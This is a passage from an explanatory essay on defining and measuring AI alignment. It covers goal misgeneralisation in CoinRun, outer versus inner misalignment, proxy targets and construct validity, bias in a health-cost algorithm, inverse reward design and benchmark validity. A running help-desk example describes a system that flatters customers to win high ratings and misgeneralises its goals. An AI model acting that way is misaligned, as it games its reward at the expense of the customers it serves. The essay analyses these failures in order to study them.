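A newer definition avoids those probabilities. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both objectives have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. An agent trained on $U$ misgeneralises if it is optimal for $U$ in training but, on new distributions, is optimal for some other $\tilde U$ and does very badly on $U$.

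Their example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If the training snippets are simple enough that every label is right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are the same task on those snippets. The two tasks have different answers on code with a bug that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training may return any agent that is optimal for $U$ in an ambiguous environment, it may return one that pursues a very different $\tilde U$ elsewhere.

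The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption. Real training methods don't pick at random among equally good agents, and in CoinRun they reliably produced agents that moved to the right. The theorem rules out a guarantee against misgeneralisation but doesn't indicate how often it happens. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. An observer can't infer an agent's choices in new situations without assuming something about how its goal relates to the one it was trained on, but assuming a statistical relationship can be enough to limit what those choices might be.

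The definition is also too loose, because it places no restriction on $\tilde U$. A help desk that breaks down on a new product and answers every question with "banana" is optimal for an objective that rewards saying "banana", so it would count as pursuing the wrong goal when it is simply broken. The definition is too strict in another respect, because an agent that heads for the wrong end of the level but occasionally falls into a pit isn't optimal for any natural objective, and so may not count as pursuing the wrong goal.

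### Which kind of failure is it?

Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, sorts the behaviour of a trained policy in a new environment into four cases:

| Behaviour in the new environment | Original reward there | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | – | Failure of capability |
| Competent and desirable | – | Aligned |
| Competent but undesirable | High | Outer misalignment |
| Competent but undesirable | Low | Inner misalignment |

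Constant flattery is an outer failure because customers give it high ratings. Running past the coin is an inner failure because it earns nothing.

Ngo points out that the scheme requires us to evaluate the original reward in the new environment. This is easy in CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points wherever it is. But suppose the company lets its rating-trained help desk order spare parts, which the help desk never did in training, and it orders an expensive replacement for everyone. If customers rated the chat when it ended, the ratings would probably be high, and this would be an outer failure. If they rated it after the bill arrived, the ratings would be low, and the same behaviour would be an inner failure. The training ratings all came from chats that cost customers nothing, so they don't determine which way of extending the reward is right.

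For this reason Ngo also suggests classifying failures by their cause. A failure is outer if better training rewards would easily have prevented it, and inner if the learning method strongly tends to generalise badly. By this standard CoinRun is still an inner failure, since none of its rewards were wrong. But the remedy was to move a few coins, which didn't change the reward rule or the learning method.

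Another option is to look inside the model. Ngo proposes defining a policy's goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with its estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. The CoinRun result suggests this will be difficult, because anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" much more broadly, to mean the whole gap between a trained model's expected loss and the lowest possible loss. That gap includes ordinary mistakes, such as misclassified photographs, so the term no longer distinguishes an incompetent model from one that competently pursues a wrong goal.

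### Can a loss be aligned with anything?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to the terms themselves. In *four usages of loss in ai*, he argues that it has no clear meaning to call a loss "aligned" with a goal. Suppose someone has written a loss that is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. Turner lists several things this could mean:

- An agent can get a low loss on the actual computer only by writing a good novel.
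- In some mathematical idealisation, the loss is lowest only for text that we would rightly consider a good novel.
- Training with this loss, in a particular set-up, produces a model that readily writes good novels.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If an agent can overwrite the memory that holds its loss, the first claim is false, but the second may still be true. The CoinRun reward satisfies the second, because only a policy that gets the coin does best across levels with coins in many different places. With the original training levels, it fails the third. With random coins in 2% of levels, the same reward comes much closer to satisfying the third. In that sense, "aligned" describes the reward, the levels and the network together.

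Turner views a loss as a source of updates to the network's parameters. It works like a chisel, which needn't resemble the finished statue. He thinks researchers should specify how they want a model to think and explain why training with a given loss would make it think that way. His follow-up, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, adds that people didn't acquire their values by faithfully adopting some grading procedure, so there is little reason to demand this of AI.

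The best reply came from a commenter at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who proposed the more modest question of whether a policy that behaves badly receives a high loss. If it does, gradient descent will tend to correct the behaviour, given enough time. The remaining worries are difficulties in optimisation and failures that do catastrophic harm before training can correct them. A low loss across a broad range of training environments is also some reason to expect a low loss in others. The commenter's question gives "outer aligned" a definite meaning without implying that the model cares about its loss.

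Another commenter argued that a designer who already rewards exactly the right behaviour could only make things worse by switching to a reward that sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour. Turner replied that it would be clearer to say that a bad action was rewarded. For failures that occur during training, the two sides seem to disagree mainly about wording. The commenter's claim is too strong, though, because Razin and colleagues found that training on some inaccurate proxies raises the true reward faster, early on, than training on the true reward itself.

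They differ more on how to predict behaviour in new situations. The ARC commenter said that reasoning from updates should be shown to predict the behaviour of existing systems at least as well as the alternative, which for a language model is to ask what the best next word would be, given what the model knows. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind, though only in small mazes.

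They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. The training reward doesn't determine which object an agent should prefer, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more popular object in 90% of the rest. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences.

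Brown and Young then represented each agent by a few variables and simulated how reward would update those variables during training. With additional agents, including some trained alongside distractor objects, the simulation predicted preferences well even for kinds of training sequence that they hadn't used to fit it. This supports Turner's claim that the history of updates matters as well as the final objective.

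But the details probably depend on the set-up. Brown and Young's agents generally gave more weight to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape.

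## Can a definition tell us whether the formal target is what we meant?

Every definition so far compares two objectives that somebody has already written down. A regret bound needs a target loss, a distance between rewards needs a target reward, and the overoptimisation experiments used a simulator's score or a large reward model as the target. In the help desk example, the target is a column of numbers giving the chance that each reply solves the problem. Somebody has to produce those numbers, and their method can have its own faults.

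### The target may be another proxy

Suppose the company phones customers the next day and asks whether the problem is solved. The thorough reply scores 0.90 and the careful reply 0.80. But the thorough reply involves waiting while the customer tries the fix, which favours fixes that work on the spot, such as a restart, and some of these don't last. After a month, perhaps 75% of problems are still solved after careful replies and only 60% after thorough ones. A system with no regret on the next-day target would have a regret of 0.15 on the one-month target. Theorems about the next-day target would still be true, but they wouldn't reveal this regret.

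The company could switch to the one-month figure, but that has problems too, since some customers will have stopped complaining because they bought a new router. This is the *regress argument*. Comparing a proxy with a written target only establishes alignment with that target, and checking whether the target is what people meant requires something further to compare it with. The EPIC distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so we can write the difficulty as

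$$d(\text{proxy},\text{intended goal})\le d(\text{proxy},\text{written target})+d(\text{written target},\text{intended goal}).$$

With the flattering reply excluded, the first term on the right is 0.03 for the help desk. The last term could be anything up to 1, and improving the proxy does not reduce it. Aligned-PAC has the same unknown in its choice of the distribution of requirements.

Real systems contain many such steps. As LaCroix (2026) describes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the task is a proxy for a real-world problem, the objective function is a proxy for the true objective, and training data and benchmarks are proxies for the conditions the system will face. Agreement can vanish along such a chain. If one measure has a correlation of $a$ with a second, which has a correlation of $b$ with a third, then the correlation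 between the two ends can be as low as

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a=b=0.7$, this is −0.02. Two links that most people would call strong therefore don't guarantee that the ends are even positively related.

The regress argument means that support for the target has to come from outside the formal definitions. In practice, the regress often ends with people who can judge a single case without a formula, as the human validator assumption supposes. The definitions are still useful because they establish what follows if the written target is right.

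### Testing a measure without a perfect one

Psychologists and educational researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or good teaching directly. They call the thing they want to measure a *construct*, and the procedure that turns observations into a number its *operationalisation*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the number as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt the idea for computer scientists and divide it into seven aspects. Applied to the help desk's ratings, they look like this:

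| Aspect | Question | Example for customer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Would someone who reads the chats rate flattery highest? |
| Content validity | Do they cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | Do customers also rate politeness, or their own mood? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with measures that already have good support? | Do engineers who inspect the routers agree? |
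| Discriminant validity | Do they track something they shouldn't? | Do ratings rise with the number of compliments? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that went into neither score nor model? | Do highly rated customers call back less often? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support well-founded claims about the construct? | Do experienced staff get better ratings than trainees? |
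| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | What does a system learn if engineers train it on them? |

None of these checks requires a perfect target. Repeat calls are also an imperfect measure, but the company can learn a lot from them because their errors have different causes from the errors in the ratings. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and rests on argument, so no score can prove that a measure is valid.

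Machine learning mostly relies on a small part of this list. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses a similar scheme by the psychologist Samuel Messick and notes that practitioners are most familiar with the question of whether a score predicts outside criteria. The consequential aspect is the closest to reward hacking. A measure can be valid for one use but not another. Under the reference policy, the ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with solved problems, which might be good enough for a monthly report but was disastrous for training.

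Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this wouldn't show that any of them measures crime, since some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are mistaken.

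### Health care costs as a stand-in for health

A proxy can pass the usual accuracy checks and still be seriously wrong. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to choose patients. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had its inputs, scores and objective, as well as the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

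The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, without using race as an input. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged \$5,147 and White patients' \$4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the software automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above this threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

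This happens because Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers attribute the difference to unequal access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimates Black patients' needs, so more data or a better model would not have helped.

Changing the objective did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each.

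| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict each other's outcomes fairly well, and each is a defensible measure of need, but the choice between them nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. A new index that combined predicted health with predicted costs cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

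Human review made much less difference. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the outcome is a proxy. For example, knowing how far a patient lives from a clinic could help a model predict costs, because people who live far away get less care. Including that distance would then lower those patients' scores even if they were just as ill as patients who live nearby.

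The number of chronic conditions is another proxy. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so the count may miss conditions in patients with poor access to care. The programmes are also meant for patients who would *benefit* most, and developers assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to show that costs were a poor substitute for the true target without having that target. Blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, and these measurements don't have the same faults as a diagnosis count.

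### Good teaching, according to whom?

*Knowledge without Wisdom* tests a longer chain, from language models' ratings of teaching to experts' ratings to what students learn. Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with students' mistakes. The lessons came from a study of about 350 teachers in four American school districts, in which trained raters had scored videos of them. That study also estimated each teacher's *value added*, or how much their students progressed over a year compared with what earlier results and other characteristics would predict.

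The researchers compared two sets of scores using Kendall's $\tau$. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of lesson pairs that have the same order in both sets, minus the share that have opposite orders. If a model's scores and an expert's scores give the same order for 60% of pairs, $\tau$ is 0.2.

Models that agreed more closely with the experts were no better, and often worse, at identifying lessons by teachers whose students learned more. The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts, so combining them didn't help. Giving more weight to models that scored high on a benchmark of teaching knowledge often reduced agreement with learning gains, as did counting only the ratings on which three models were unanimous. Occasionally, a smaller or older model agreed slightly better with learning gains than the others, and less well with the experts. This often seemed to be because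 it ignored the rating instructions and responded to superficial features of the transcripts that happened to go with higher gains.

Hardy and Kim also analysed the squared difference between each model's rating and the teacher's value added, with both on a common scale. They conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably explains only 15% of the variation in this error. This probably understates how much those choices matter, because another 33% came from interactions in which a model's error depended on the transcript together with the aspect of teaching or the prompt. Changing the model can therefore make a large difference to individual lessons, even if no model is consistently better. The estimated share for the prompt alone was 2%, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%.

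The study treats value added as the intended impact and calls it the gold standard for measuring effects on learning. Jacobs and Wallach, however, use a value-added system as an example of poor measurement, citing an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Random errors like this would bring $\tau$ closer to zero but would not, on average, make it negative, so noise alone is an unconvincing explanation for the reversals. Test scores may still miss part of what the experts value. Value added also summarises a whole year, while each model read part of one lesson. The study gives good reason not to treat agreement with experts as evidence of better learning, but it can't determine whether expert judgement or value added is closer to good teaching.

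### Why behaviour does not reveal what people want

Instead of writing a target, developers could try to infer it from what people do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows why this requires more than data. The paper describes a person by a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

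At the help desk, customers give the flattering reply a rating of 0.90. They may want flattery and rate it accurately, or want their problem solved but judge badly after being praised, or dislike flattery and rate replies in the opposite order to their preferences. By choosing a suitable planner for each reward, we can make all three explanations predict the same ratings in every situation, so more ratings would never distinguish them.

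Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. A few extra lines can turn a program that does this into a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes about as little code, and so does combining a reward that is always zero with a planner that follows fixed habits. All these explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible one. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is probably more complex, because it must also specify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

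The theorem allows for a constant difference in complexity, which could be large enough to matter in practice, so it doesn't prove that the simplest explanation is always wrong. But it removes the reason to expect simplicity alone to identify the right one. People understand each other reasonably well because they share assumptions, for example that someone who later expresses regret probably made a mistake. Reward models for language models usually rest on the assumption that people tend to choose the answer they value more. Under that assumption, consistently high ratings for flattery count as evidence that flattery is good, and the ratings can't show whether the assumption is right.

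### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* makes an explicit assumption about the designers. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that designers usually write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r$ the true one and $M$ the situations the designers considered, then

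$$P(r\mid\tilde r,M)\;\propto\;P(r)\,P(\tilde r\mid r,M),\qquad P(\tilde r\mid r,M)\;\propto\;e^{\beta J_r(\pi_{\tilde r})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that the written reward produces in those situations, $J_r$ is that policy's true return, and $\beta$ describes how reliably designers choose well. The probabilities on the right sum to 1 over the rewards the designers could have written.

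Suppose the company designed its reward for a system that could send only scripted, careful or thorough replies. The company considered rewarding high ratings, which would lead to thorough replies, or short chats, which would lead to scripted ones. The system starts with equal probability on two possible goals for the company, satisfied customers (the rating column in our table) and solved problems (the target column). With $\beta=10$, the company would choose ratings with probability 0.92 if it wanted satisfied customers and 0.98 if it wanted solved problems. These probabilities are so close that seeing the company choose ratings raises the system's probability for solved problems only from 50% to 52%.

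When flattery later becomes available, it has a higher rating than the thorough reply, but the system still sends the thorough reply because its expected value is 0.83, compared with 0.54 for flattery. An experiment with a similar structure gave a simulated robot a reward written for a landscape without lava. In a new landscape with lava, a robot that took this reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that remained uncertain about the lava's value and planned cautiously usually avoided it.

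But suppose the company had considered flattery when it chose ratings. A company that wanted solved problems would then have chosen them with a probability of only 0.05. The system would become 95% confident that the company wanted satisfied customers, and it would flatter everyone. Inverse reward design protects against situations that designers overlooked, but it can make a system more confident in a mistake they made about situations they considered. It also requires a list of possible targets that includes the right one.

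### Identifying the task a user has in mind

A language model can also ask the user what they want. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which part of the state is hidden, and here the hidden part is what the user really wants. In the tests, another language model plays a user who has an exact task in mind but begins with a vague request. For example, the user wants a particular toy excavator but begins by saying "I need something to keep him busy." The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns before it starts work. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 possible tasks, including the right one.

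When requests were vague, 14 models put the right task first an average of 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used little or no additional reasoning and are older than today's best.

The ability to identify a task was partly separate from the ability to do it. In the shopping tests, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they knew exactly what the user wanted. When they had to find out, their averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means ranking the right task first and 0 means ranking it last. Capability varied more in the other two settings, where it explained 43% of the differences between models on this scale in professional work and 50% in coding. Dai and colleagues attribute a further 39% in each of these settings to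 a component unrelated to capability. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 models, but the shopping result alone shows that doing a known task well doesn't guarantee that a model will identify the right one.

The models seemed to have more trouble asking useful questions than interpreting the answers. GPT-5.4, for instance, usually began work within two turns. When people took the assistant's role for five shopping items, they identified the right product in 48% of 50 conversations. The best model did so 37% of the time, and the median model about 25%. After reading the conversations that people had conducted, the median model identified the right product 49.5% of the time. With so few conversations, the difference between people and the best model could be chance, but the improvement from reading better questions and answers is harder to explain that way.

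Reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate in shopping from 15% to 24% and reduced the share of conversations in which it was confident but wrong from 53% to 19%.

These tests can measure success because every simulated user has a complete description of the task. A real customer may not know whether they want a cheap repair or a new router until someone explains the difference. In that case, the assistant's questions help form the target rather than recover one that already existed.

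### When passing the check is the goal

For some tasks, the regress ends almost immediately. A mathematician who wants a proof of a particular theorem can state the theorem in a language such as Lean, and a program can check every step of a proposed proof. If the program works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem is true, no matter how a system found the proof or what reward it was pursuing.

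The statement itself may still be wrong. Someone who wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 might write that, for every $n$, there is a prime $p$ such that $p+2$ is also prime, but forget to require that $p$ is larger than $n$. The pair 3 and 5 then proves the statement for every $n$. But a reader can find this mistake by reading one line, while checking a long proof by hand could take months.

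Software tests rarely have this property. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problem reports from open-source projects and uses tests to judge their fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

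Such errors can rank the worse model first. Suppose model A correctly fixes 80% of problems and model B correctly fixes 70%. Suppose also that the tests reject all incorrect fixes, but wrongly reject 30% of A's correct fixes because they are unusual. They reject only 10% of B's correct fixes, because B has seen the original fixes. A then scores 56% and B scores 63%. Adding thousands of similar problems would make us more certain of this ranking without correcting it.

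Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades a code change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This can cover qualities that tests leave out, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code. It is closer to what many developers want from a coding system, but maintainers disagree with each other and sometimes merge code with bugs.

Benchmarks often lack strong evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".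 The reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam. Students can't use calculators in the exam, so its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

When critics replace a benchmark that models have passed, people sometimes accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that replacing it is often reasonable, because a benchmark is a proxy for intelligence and a surprising success can reveal what the proxy leaves out. That defence is most convincing if critics can explain the omission independently of the model's score, since otherwise they could reject any success.

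### What is wrong with using proxies?

Neth's main question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. The paper starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, when attributes compete for limited resources, fully optimising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Neth points out that this isn't always harmful overall.

Suppose we value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so that total value is $x+y$. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le20$. The best possible total is 6.64, with both at 3.32. If we maximise only happiness, it reaches 4.25 and beauty falls to zero. The total then drops from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2.

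Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for unlimited losses holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. It also excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm under such measures. Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. Actual Balance holds when both start at 3 but not when both start at 2.

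Given the earlier theorem, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is useful because it makes clear what someone has to believe to expect harm. For the help desk, they would have to believe that honesty about the warranty competes with ratings, and that no improvement elsewhere could make up for losing it completely.

An imperfect proxy can still be the best option available. Suppose finding out exactly what we want and pursuing it would use up 3 units of value, leaving a total of at most 3.64. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising happiness alone gives 4.25, which is better than either paying that 3 units or doing nothing. Stopping when happiness reaches 4, just before further gains require giving up beauty, is better still, with a total of 6. If both start at 3, doing nothing is the best of the three original options.

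Neth therefore suggests optimising a proxy only until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. This requires us to know whether true value is rising or falling, but not its exact amount. Even the direction may be hard to tell if harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes.

These examples assume that everyone agrees about the true value. LaCroix's account, which borrows from economic theory about delegating work to an agent, doesn't make this assumption. It separates three sources of misalignment: the system's objective may differ from the intended one, the people who delegate to it may lack information about what it does, and different people may want different things. Progress on one need not help with the others. The help desk could replace ratings with an excellent measure of solved problems and still be unable to check how the system solves them. If the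 system solves them by sending everyone a free router, customers may be pleased while shareholders object, and a single target column leaves out this disagreement.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what we give up for that alignment. This usefully corrects definitions that assume a single designer, but the three categories don't fit every failure equally well. LaCroix links inner alignment to a lack of information, yet that isn't why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. It would have done so even if its designers had understood it perfectly, though that understanding would have helped them correct it.

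LaCroix also expects alignment to be easier for narrow systems with clear objectives, and cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* uses AlphaFold2 as an example of misalignment. Biologists want to know what shape a protein takes, which forces determine that shape, and how the protein folds so quickly. AlphaFold2's loss mainly rewards accurate geometry, and no part of it rewards explaining how proteins fold. The system is therefore well aligned with the goal of predicting structures but poorly aligned with that of understanding how they form.

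Boge doesn't find this especially worrying, because the developers deliberately prioritised prediction and the predictions are valuable in their own right. It is more serious when researchers don't realise that the objective conflicts with their goal. The health software resembles that case. Its manufacturer deliberately chose to predict costs, but confirmed the effect on Black patients only after outside researchers compared the scores with medical records.
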